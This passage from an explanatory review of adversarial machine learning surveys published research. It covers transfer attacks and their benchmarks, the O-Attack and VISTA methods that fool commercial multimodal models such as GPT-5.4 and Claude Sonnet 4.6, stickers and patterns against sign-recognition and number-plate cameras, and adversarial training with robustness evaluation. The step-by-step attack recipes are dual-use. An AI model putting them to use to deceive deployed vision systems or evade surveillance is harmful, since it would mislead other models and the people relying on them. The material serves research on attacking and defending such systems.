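An attacker can instead use the queries to train a surrogate copy of the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind that returned only labels. They submitted a small set of digit images and trained a surrogate on the labels they got back. They then used the surrogate's gradient to create new images to submit, shifting each earlier image in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest. This concentrated the queries where matching the target mattered most.

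After 6,400 queries, the researchers used the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate to alter images of digits, and MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of them. Similar attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. The services had trained these classifiers on a standard digit collection that the researchers uploaded, so the tests covered commercial training software but no product in use.

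Once the attacker has built the surrogate, attacking another picture takes no queries. An attacker who already has a similar model needs no queries at all, and most recent research studies this form of transfer.

### Which transfer methods hold up

Researchers have published more than a hundred methods for making attacks transfer, often with comparisons that favour the newest method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran them under common settings. They altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They tested the altered pictures on ResNet-50, seven other ordinary networks and five defences.

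The table gives seven of the results. The last column leaves out ResNet-50.

| Attack | What the search does | Success on ResNet-50 | Average on the 12 other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step along the sign of the gradient | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | Ten smaller steps | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| DIM | Also resizes and pads the picture at random | 98.7% | 45.6% |
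| VMI-FGSM | Also uses gradients from nearby pictures | 99.6% | 48.8% |
| MEF | Looks for broad peaks in the loss | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS | Combines random transformations and random changes | 99.8% | 90.4% |

The first two rows rank in the opposite order from white-box tests. Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on the surrogate but makes the attack worse against everything else, because the extra steps mostly exploit peculiarities of ResNet-50. In the simplified calculation, they follow the private part of the gradient.

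The later rows all add some form of averaging. Momentum carries gradients over from earlier steps, so a direction has to keep proving useful:

*g*ₜ₊₁ = μ · *g*ₜ + (current gradient ÷ the sum of its absolute values).

The factor μ sets how slowly old gradients fade. DIM averages over sizes and positions, and VMI-FGSM averages over neighbouring pictures. MEF searches for broad peaks in the loss, which has a similar effect. A hidden model's loss will peak in slightly different places from the surrogate's, so a picture on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss can easily miss the corresponding peak of the hidden model's loss.

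VMI-FGSM also shows how weak comparisons have exaggerated progress. Of the 21 gradient methods that Wang and colleagues list after it, ten have a lower average success rate. Their inventors could make them look like advances by comparing them with older or weaker attacks. This ranking is not entirely fair to those ten, since VMI-FGSM computes several gradients at every step and some of its successors compute only one. The review fixes the number of steps but not the amount of computation, so the high scores of methods like OPS are probably due in part to extra gradient evaluations. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation their methods use.

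The choice of surrogates matters as much as the search. With momentum alone, attacks built on ResNet-50 succeeded an average of 27.7% of the time against the four transformers and five defences. Averaging the predictions of four convolutional networks raised this to 52.2%. More elaborate ways of combining the four mostly didn't help. The review cites four methods that adjust each surrogate's weight or regularise the gradients. In its own results, three of them did worse on average than plain averaging and the fourth did only 0.3 points better, although the review concludes that such methods beat plain averaging. MBA did clearly better, but it samples many variants of the surrogates, so it adds models to the average instead of reweighting them.

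Another approach changes the surrogate before attacking it. DRA retrains ResNet-50 so that its gradients point towards pictures less typical of the true category. The resulting attacks fooled the other 12 targets 85.8% of the time. They also fooled an adversarially trained network 70.8% of the time, the best result against that defence.

Most of the other figures for that defence are weaker evidence of successful attacks than they appear. Even the one-step attack scored 40.0% on it, I-FGSM scored 39.7%, and no gradient method exceeded 49.7%. The success rate counts every wrong label, including any that the network would have given to the unaltered picture. The similar scores across attacks suggest that most of the errors would have occurred without an attack.

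Targeted attacks, which can't easily succeed by accident, support this reading. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine, fooled the adversarially trained network 48.6% of the time when any wrong label counted, but 0.2% of the time when only a particular wrong label counted. Targeted transfer is harder on ordinary networks too. Averaged over the 12 targets other than ResNet-50, L2T's success rate dropped from 74.5% for untargeted attacks to 53.0% for targeted ones, and that of another method, STM, dropped from 70.9% to 10.7%.

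Wang and colleagues also found that some papers run their tests on pictures with fractional colour values that no image file can store, a flaw shared by the famous panda picture. Other papers use old versions of standard networks, which are easier to fool than the current ones.

Added complexity can also make attacks slower and less transferable outside image classification. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, studied attacks on models that match pictures with captions. The usual attack alters the caption, then the picture, then the caption again. They dropped the last stage and gave more weight in the other two to how the words relate to the picture. This improved transfer by 8 to 15 percentage points over the best earlier method on one collection and took about 36% of the time. They had also tried more elaborate loss functions, which mainly raised the success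 rate on the surrogate.

### O-Attack and commercial multimodal models

Commercial multimodal models are harder targets because they answer in words, without scores, and may share little with any surrogate model an attacker can download. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, nevertheless fooled ten of them most of the time. Their attack, O-Attack, uses three public versions of CLIP and never queries the targets.

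O-Attack starts with a source photograph, say of a butterfly, and a target picture, say of a man asleep in bed with cats. It looks for a change of at most 16/255 to the photograph that will make other models describe the man and the cats. The program takes 300 steps, and each one works like this:

1. Cut ten random crops from the altered photograph and ten from the target picture, and resize them.
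2. Feed them to the three CLIP models while randomly switching off some of the connections inside each model. The share switched off tends to grow as the attack proceeds.
3. Measure how similar the altered crops are to the target crops, using several of the late layers in each model instead of only the last.
4. Measure how much better the altered crops match a caption of the target than a caption of the source.
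5. Adjust the photograph to raise the average of these scores and to reduce their variance.

The loss in step 5 is

−μᵥ + λᵥσᵥ² + α · (−μₜ + λₜσₜ²),

where μᵥ and σᵥ² are the mean and variance of the picture scores across all 30 combinations of model and crop, μₜ and σₜ² are the same for the caption scores, and the other symbols are weights. The variance terms extend the averaging idea. Suppose one change gives three surrogates similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.3, and another gives all three 0.5. The averages are equal, but the first change evidently depends on something the third model lacks, and a hidden model might lack it too. The variance is 0.32 for the first change and zero for the second, so the program prefers the second.

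Targeting late layers as well as the final one helps an attack transfer to other models because the match between pictures and words isn't confined to the final layer. When Nie and colleagues compared CLIP with two open multimodal models, some pairs of earlier layers resembled each other more than the final layers did. An attack aimed only at the final layer risks fitting details specific to one model's output.

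For each row, the "best earlier" column below shows the highest figure among six earlier attacks. Two of them, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, use the same surrogates as O-Attack.

| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | Best earlier attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
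| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 77.1% |

The advance is smaller than the jump from 36.2% to 77.1% suggests, because the best earlier attack already averaged 65.5%. On Claude and Gemini, O-Attack leads its closest rival by only three to five points, and the Gemini model is a small, inexpensive version. The improvement on GPT-5.4 is much larger. AnyAttack, the attack network trained on 400 million pictures, averaged just 2.1%.

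More surrogates and more crops both helped, with diminishing returns. On six of the models, the average was 60.0% with one surrogate, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. Using three crops instead of ten lowered the average from 81.4% to 71.7% but cut the time per picture from about 245 to 86 seconds on one graphics card. Lowering the budget to 8/255 had a larger effect, reducing the average on these models to 47.7%.

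### What counts as success

A multimodal model has no fixed list of labels, so researchers have to decide how wrong its description must be for an attack to count as successful. Nie and colleagues had each model under attack describe both the altered photograph and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and they counted any score above 0.5 as a success. The language model's instructions defined a score from 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject seen from a different perspective or with details missing.

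Many descriptions that pass such a test still mention the source image, because the attack adds a false subject more reliably than it removes the true one. When the attack tried to turn a motorboat into sheep in a field, several models described sheep in a red truck, and a few included the name "Yamaha" on its side. An image of a toy fire engine, altered to pass as geese on a lake, was described as geese beside a colourful dock. Some descriptions also indicated that something was wrong with the image, including one that called it "distorted, glitched". As the threshold for success rises towards 0.9, the success rate on many of the models approaches zero.

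In a separate test that didn't depend on the judge's opinion of a caption, the researchers asked six of the commercial models questions about 300 source photographs. The models' average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1% after the attack, which is strong evidence that they no longer recognize what the photograph shows, whatever they report instead.

The evidence that people would still see the original subject is weaker. Nie and colleagues measured the size of the changes and showed examples, but size does not reliably predict what people notice. In pictures changed by up to 16/255, the original subject is usually still obvious, but an observer might well notice the alteration.

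### The same models in another laboratory

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested several of the same attacks and got very different results. They also introduced an attack called VISTA, which covers parts of the photograph, queries a multimodal model about the result, and records which covered parts change the answer most. It then concentrates the permitted changes on those parts, using gradients from eight surrogate models. One version queries an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never contacts the target, while the other sends 121 queries per picture to the target itself.

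| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, questions to Qwen3-VL | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, questions to the target | 97% | 85% | 70% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the two older attacks far better than the other models did. Without the step that finds where to make the changes, VISTA's success rate fell from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5. Querying the target doesn't help by itself. AttackVLM, an older attack that uses the target's answers to refine the picture, succeeded between 0% and 3% of the time.

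The two papers report different success rates for M-Attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nie and colleagues found 42.8%, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found 9%, despite using an easier threshold of 0.3. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested only 100 pairs of pictures, but chance alone would rarely move a rate of 9% above about 16%. The surrogates differed, and perhaps so did the picture sizes and the settings of the commercial service, which can change without notice. Nobody has worked out which of these differences explains the gap. Another laboratory testing the same commercial model with a different set-up may therefore find a success rate several times higher or lower.

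The easier threshold also makes VISTA's results look stronger than they are. Each target picture had three keywords assigned in advance. On Claude, the version that doesn't query the target got at least one keyword into the description 73% of the time, but at least two only 24% of the time and all three only 10%. On GPT-5, M-Attack got two keywords into 63% of its descriptions and this version of VISTA into 35%, even though their success rates were nearly equal. Errors by the automatic judge don't explain this, since it agreed with human raters on 93.7% of 300 samples.

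Newer models seem to resist older attacks better, but the evidence is mixed. M-Attack had reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 96% on GPT-5, but Nie and colleagues measured only 29.1% on GPT-5.4. Nie and colleagues used a stricter threshold, which must explain part of the drop, and a smaller set of surrogates, which may explain some of it. O-Attack then raised the rate on GPT-5.4 to 77.2%, so any improvement in the model offered little protection against a better attack.

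O-Attack also succeeded against the later GPT-5.5, 64% of the time when the model answered directly and 70% when it reasoned at length first. VISTA succeeded slightly less often on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking than without it (60% versus 64%). Longer reasoning is no defence if the model's vision component has already misread the scene. GPT-5.5 was the newest OpenAI model that either group tested, so it is unclear how well later models resist these attacks.

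### Attacks on printed objects

Printing an attack introduces a different kind of uncertainty, because the printer can't reproduce every colour and the camera changes the picture's size, angle, sharpness and brightness. These changes usually ruin a fine pattern. Suppose a checkerboard of single pixels lowers a classifier's score for the right answer by 2 when it lines up perfectly. If the camera moves by one pixel, every light square lands where a dark one should be, and the pattern could raise the score by 2, making its average effect across the two positions zero. A broad blotch that lowers the score by 0.5 in both positions is a better attack, even though it is much weaker than a perfectly aligned checkerboard.

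Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, found patterns of this robust kind for eyeglass frames. Their program looked for one pattern that worked on several photographs of the same wearer. It also penalised abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels and colours that a printer can't produce. One of the researchers wore the printed frames, and a face-recognition network identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of the pictures. Success ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the researcher, the network and the person impersonated. The program had full access to the networks, so the experiment tested the attack under unknown viewing conditions but not against a hidden model.

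Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) gave the method its general form and its name, expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their program tries to

maximise the average of log *p*(target label | *t*(*x*′)) − λ · *D*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) over random transformations *t*.

*D* measures how different the altered and unaltered objects look after the same transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At each step, the program draws a batch of random transformations, applies them to the current version, and averages the gradients. For a solid object, *t* simulates a photograph with a random camera position, distance, light and background. The simulation has to be differentiable so that backpropagation can carry the gradient back to the colours on the object's surface.

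Athalye and colleagues printed a toy turtle with the resulting colours and photographed it 100 times from different angles. An ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in only two. A baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59 of its photographs. The method's success depends on the range of conditions it simulates. With a wider range, fewer patterns work under all the conditions, so the changes usually have to be larger.

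Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, confined the change to a small round sticker but allowed it any colours, with no attempt to hide it. Their program pastes the sticker into random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusts it to raise the average score for "toaster". Because the average covers different photographs, the sticker works in scenes the attacker has never seen. When the sticker lay next to a banana, the classifier VGG-16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The team also averaged over several classifiers as well as photographs, and tested the resulting sticker on a classifier they had left out.

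The sticker fooled the classifiers more often than an equally large photograph of a real toaster did, so its slight resemblance to a toaster doesn't fully explain why it worked.

The most widely reported of these experiments appears in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. They confined the changes to rectangles that could pass for vandalism, and optimised them using photographs of real signs at different distances and angles. In video from a moving car, the classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the frames tested. The researchers had trained this small classifier themselves and gave it pictures already cropped to the sign. No car on sale worked like that, so the experiment did not show whether the stickers would affect one.

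### Traffic signs and number-plate cameras

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of production cars. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one system but often failed on other systems. Overall success was much lower than earlier academic papers suggested.

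They attribute much of the difference to a design feature common in commercial systems, which they call spatial memorisation. Once the system has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it, even if the sign is no longer visible to the camera. An attack meant to hide a sign therefore has to work in nearly every frame. If it fools the detector in 85% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance of hiding the sign for ten frames in a row is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, so the true chance could be much higher, though still below 85%.

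Memory helps an attack that makes the system see a sign that isn't there. If the system detects a fake sign in only 10% of frames, the chance that it detects the sign at least once in 20 frames is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and it then remembers the sign. The success rate per frame, which most earlier papers report, can therefore greatly understate how well these attacks work and greatly overstate how well attacks that hide real signs work.

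In a public demonstration in August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a commercial number-plate camera made by Flock. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen presented the project at the Def Con security conference and told reporters, "We proved it was effective."

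Swearingen makes the pattern with a program that learns by trial and error. The program paints a pattern over an object, tests whether detection software still finds the object, and adjusts the pattern if it does. This is a query attack on surrogates, which Swearingen hopes will transfer to cameras whose software he can't inspect. He reports running about 31 million tests and finding patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. He links some of these detectors to the software behind commercial systems.

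These are the inventor's own figures, for software he could run as often as he liked. For the Flock camera, TechSpot doesn't report the number of passes, the success rate or a comparison with the same car in its ordinary paint. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the camera would have missed the car anyway. Even if the software doesn't register a car, it might still read the plate, and a person watching the footage could find the car, probably more easily than a plain one. To show that the pattern works, a tester would need to make repeated passes at different speeds and in different light, with and without the pattern, and record what the system logged each time.

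## Retraining on the failures, and measuring what is left

Engineers can train a classifier on the failures that an automatic search finds. Training once on a fixed collection often achieves little, because a new search finds new failures in the retrained classifier. This happened when Nguyen and colleagues retrained on fooling images of digits. Adversarial training instead repeats the search at every training step, against the classifier's current weights.

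### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

minimise over θ the average of [max over δ in *S* of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*)] over the training pictures.

θ stands for the weights and *S* for the changes within the perturbation budget. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the engineer's. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large neural network, so a short run of projected gradient descent (PGD) stands in for it. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues train roughly like this:

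1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled pictures and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Improve each change with ten steps of PGD, of 2/255 each, against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using the labels of the originals.
4. Use backpropagation to find how this loss depends on each weight, and adjust the weights to lower it.
5. Discard the attacked pictures. The next step will attack the new weights from scratch.

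Because of the ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. In step 3, most recent work uses a loss called TRADES, which adds the error on the unaltered picture to β times a measure of how much the attack changes the classifier's output. A larger β increases robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy, at least up to a point.

In the linear model of cats and dogs, one cat picture scored 1.5, and an attack could lower the score by 1.93 because the small weights on all 3,072 inputs added up. Suppose 500 of those inputs supply 1.2 of the 1.5. A model that ignores the others scores the unaltered picture at only 1.2, but an attack can lower that score by only 500 × 0.00063, or about 0.31, so the model still classifies the picture as a cat. Adversarial training therefore favours inputs that each carry a lot of evidence. The ignored inputs did contain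 some information, though, so the retrained model will probably get some unaltered pictures wrong that the original got right.

### An attack network as the training partner

An attack network could replace the search in step 2, since it produces a change in one pass and keeps what it has learned from one batch to the next. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained a classifier *f* and an attack network *g* together from random weights. The classifier tries to minimise, and the attack network to maximise,

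the sum of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ · *L*(*f*(*x* + ε*g*(*x*)), *y*) over the training pictures.

A tanh layer keeps the change within the budget ε. Wang and Yu set λ to 1, which gives unaltered and attacked pictures equal weight. This is a GAN with the classifier in place of the discriminator, except that the engineers want to keep the classifier. Lee, Han and Lee tried something similar in 2017, but their attack network received the classifier's gradient as input. Wang and Yu point out that this complicates its updates, because the input depends on the classifier's weights.

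Training two networks against each other is unstable because each update to one changes the problem the other has to solve. If an update to the classifier leaves the attack network on a steep slope, the next attack update pushes the loss back up, and training oscillates. To reduce this, Wang and Yu added (γ/2) · ‖∇*F*‖² to the classifier's loss, where *F* is the sum above, ∇*F* is its gradient with respect to the attack network's weights, and γ is 0.01. This term penalizes classifier updates that leave the attack network on a steep slope. The gradient is zero wherever neither network can improve locally, so the extra term doesn't move the solutions.

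The classifier also tended to overpower the attack network. Training could settle at a point where the attack network seemed unable to improve, although a few more updates would have made it stronger. Wang and Yu therefore gave the attack network five updates for every update of the classifier, and 25 on handwritten digits. Each of these updates needs a pass through both networks, so on digits the method saved no computation compared with ten steps of PGD.

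They compared four ways of training the same CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/256:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 57.3% | 1.3% |
| On a fixed set of attacks made against another network | 87.2% | 57.9% | 11.4% |
| On PGD attacks, renewed at every step | 75.3% | 47.6% | 41.2% |
| Against an attack network | 91.1% | 72.8% | 44.3% |

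The second row shows how little a classifier gains from attacks that do not adapt to it. There are reasons to doubt the apparent advantage in the last row. Accuracy falls by 28 points between the one-step and the ten-step attack, whereas Mądry and colleagues' hardened network lost only six points between one step and seven. The drop was even larger on photographs of house numbers, from 91.5% to 38.0%. The classifier had evidently learned to resist the kind of change that a single step finds, and a longer attack might well lower both ten-step figures further. The PGD row is also a weak baseline, since Mądry and colleagues had already reported 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% after twenty steps, with a larger network.

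On handwritten digits, where PGD training is easier, it gave 92.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 87.1% for training against an attack network. This is as expected, since training against an attack network leaves out many of the changes that a separate search for each picture would find.

A stronger attack network didn't help either. Wang and Yu tried several designs on an undefended classifier. The best lowered its accuracy to 6%, and one that received only random numbers lowered it to 45%. They then trained a new classifier against each design, but accuracy under ten-step PGD was always between 33% and 38%. They found that step sizes and the number of updates mattered more than the design.

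Wang and Yu recommend their method mainly against attackers who can't inspect the classifier. Against attacks transferred from other networks, it kept 67% to 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 56% to 74% for PGD training. Much of that lead comes from its accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 16 points higher.

PGD training also protects only within the budget it trained on, and recoloured or newly generated pictures easily fool the trained models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of testing methods, cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that ran nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths against 16 models. Each model's worst accuracy was below random guessing, even for models whose average across attacks had improved.

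### What hardened classifiers achieve, and what they cost

Most researchers still use PGD training, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks the results. The survey *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all 186 hardened models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack at 8/255 (its robust accuracy).

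The best ordinary model gets 995 right when nobody is attacking. An engineer who installs the hardened model instead accepts about 64 mistakes per 1,000 pictures where there could have been five. On harder collections the average cost is larger:

| Test and budget | Models | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to ordinary model of the same design |
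|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The last column is the better estimate of how much the training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models are often larger or use a more modern design. It covers only models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same design, which leaves just ten on CIFAR-100 and nine in the L2 test.

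Even this column may understate how much accuracy is lost to hardening. About a quarter of the hardened CIFAR-10 models were trained on extra data, and Bunzel took many of the accuracies for ordinary models from older papers and training recipes. Nobody has trained hardened and ordinary versions of all these networks on the same data with equal care.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the survey doesn't cover the whole field. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported a transformer with 95.76% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 74.97% robust accuracy. Out of 10,000 pictures, it misclassifies about 30 more under attack than the leader in Bunzel's survey, but about 200 fewer when the pictures are unaltered, a trade most users would surely prefer.

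Most of the progress since Mądry and colleagues seems to come from training on generated pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and a diffusion model can generate millions more. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on the real pictures alone, its accuracy was 56.9% under forty steps of PGD and 77.2% on unaltered pictures. With nine generated pictures for every real one, these figures rose to 73.8% and 94.4%.

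### How far more data and computation could go

If generated pictures help this much, perhaps enough of them would solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this could go. They trained eight convolutional networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. They also varied the quality of the pictures, which they measured by FID, where 0 is a perfect match. Then they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the experiment:

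loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*.

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training pictures. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects *E*, the remaining loss. The formula multiplies *B* and *E* each by a power of (1 + FID), so poor pictures raise both.

According to the law, if the pictures are good, the best use of ten times as much computation is to make the network about three times as large and train it on about three times as many pictures. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights beat it, 71.6% to 70.7%, although the older one had 267 million weights and used as much computation in training. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a much larger network on 500 million examples and reached 73.71%, a record at the time.

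The law predicted that even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality and an unlimited network, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, which is also the paper's estimate of human performance. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as the paper's record model used. That much computation would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

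The exact figure is unreliable because it extends the curve by a factor of several billion beyond the largest experiments behind the fit, which used around 10^20 operations. It also assumes the same networks and training method, and a better method could change the curve. Still, the law gives fairly good evidence that scaling up the 2024 recipe without changing it brings small and shrinking gains. The researchers fitted three versions of the law in different ways and got similar answers, and the version above also predicted the results for two image generators they had left out of the fit.

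A ceiling of 90% would make sense if people also failed on the remaining pictures. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best model got wrong under attack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and on average they got about 64% of the attacked versions right. If they had also recognised all 7,371 pictures that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%.

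This is the source of the estimate that a tenth of attacked pictures no longer fit their label. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because the three people also made mistakes on these tiny pictures before any attack. Their accuracy on the originals was roughly 89%, about 25 points higher than on the attacked versions. By a stricter count, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7% of the test set. The researchers called a picture invalid unless one person recognised it with high confidence or at least two of four labellers got it right, with GPT-4 as the fourth. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model, so the attack had apparently turned the picture into one of a different object.

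Removing the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The model still trails people by about 17 points, and the faulty labels explain only a small part of its failures. The study is small and its labellers knew the research, but the correction would have to be several times larger to change that conclusion.

### Why the measured figure can be too high

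Like any measured robust accuracy, the leading model's 75.28% is only an upper bound, because the attacks may have missed changes within the budget that would fool the model. Attacks usually miss such changes because the gradient points in a direction that doesn't lead to an error, even though one is close by.

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein demonstrate this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. The classifier's scores were so far apart that nearly every entry of the gradient rounded to zero, and 100 steps of PGD had almost no effect. They then divided all the scores by a constant, which leaves the labels unchanged because the highest score stays the highest. The gradient no longer rounded to zero, and the measured robust accuracy dropped sharply.

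Other defences mislead the attacker by adding random noise, which changes the gradient every time, or by including a step that has no gradient, such as rounding. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the whole family "obfuscated gradients". Talluri recounts that they broke seven defences from a single conference that year. An attacker can get around the noise by averaging the gradient over many draws, and around the rounding by using a smooth substitute when computing gradients and keeping the real step when classifying.

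AutoAttack automates some of these precautions. It runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far.
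- Auto-PGD aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries and no gradients, so a misleading gradient can't affect it.

In its untargeted form, the scale-free loss is

−(true category's score − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score).

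For a cat picture with scores of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and truck, this is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67. If a defence multiplies every score by 1,000, the result is still −0.67, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would vanish.

AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of nearly every defence that Croce and Hein tested, but they offered it only as a minimum test for new defences. A fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence, so AutoAttack isn't a sufficient test, although many later papers have treated it as one.

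An adaptive attack is one that a tester designs for a particular defence. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break thirteen published defences, most of which had already come with some adaptive test. They read each defence's code, worked out which part was stopping ordinary attacks, and built an attack around that part. Talluri describes 2025 work in which Kassis and colleagues showed that the robustness of purification defences such as DiffPure also collapses once the attacker computes the gradient through the diffusion model correctly and samples enough of its randomness. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES, the loss used to train many of the leading hardened models, can produce misleading gradients under some settings.

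### A defence that passed AutoAttack

A defence from 2024 called "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows how convincing a false result can look. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan designed it partly on the model of human vision. The program makes several copies of the picture at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and passes the stack through one network. Extra classifiers read off an answer at several of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores:

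1. For each layer, subtract the highest score, so that the layer's favourite category has a score of zero.
2. For each category, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each category, report the third-highest of the remaining scores.

The defence is meant to stop an attacker who fools one or two layers from deciding the result. Without any adversarial training, it had a robust accuracy of about 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced recognisable shapes instead of static. This often happens with adversarially trained networks, so it looked like independent evidence that the robustness was real.

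In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the attack used in the original evaluation. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have a misclassified neighbour within the perturbation budget, then ran the attack. It found such a neighbour only 60% of the time, so its results cannot support a claim that few errors exist.

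They then built a better attack step by step, measuring robust accuracy on 100 test pictures from each collection:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, built on a copy that replaces CrossMax with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averages the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
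| Also uses more averaging, adjusted steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack based on Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The biggest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the search. CrossMax outputs only one layer's score for each category, so its gradient probably carries little information about the other layers. The average has a more informative gradient, and images that fool the averaged version mostly fool the version with CrossMax too. None of these techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues conclude that persistence with known techniques is now enough to break a defence, and that recognisable attack patterns do not prove robustness.

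The attackers also made a mistake in the first version of their paper. Each stage of the attack measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could grow to ten times the limit. Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its pictures to a file, and a separate program compares them with the originals and tests them on the original defence. Anyone who reports that a defence is broken should do the same, because a bug in the attack can make the defence look less robust than it is.

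### Leaving the work to AI agents

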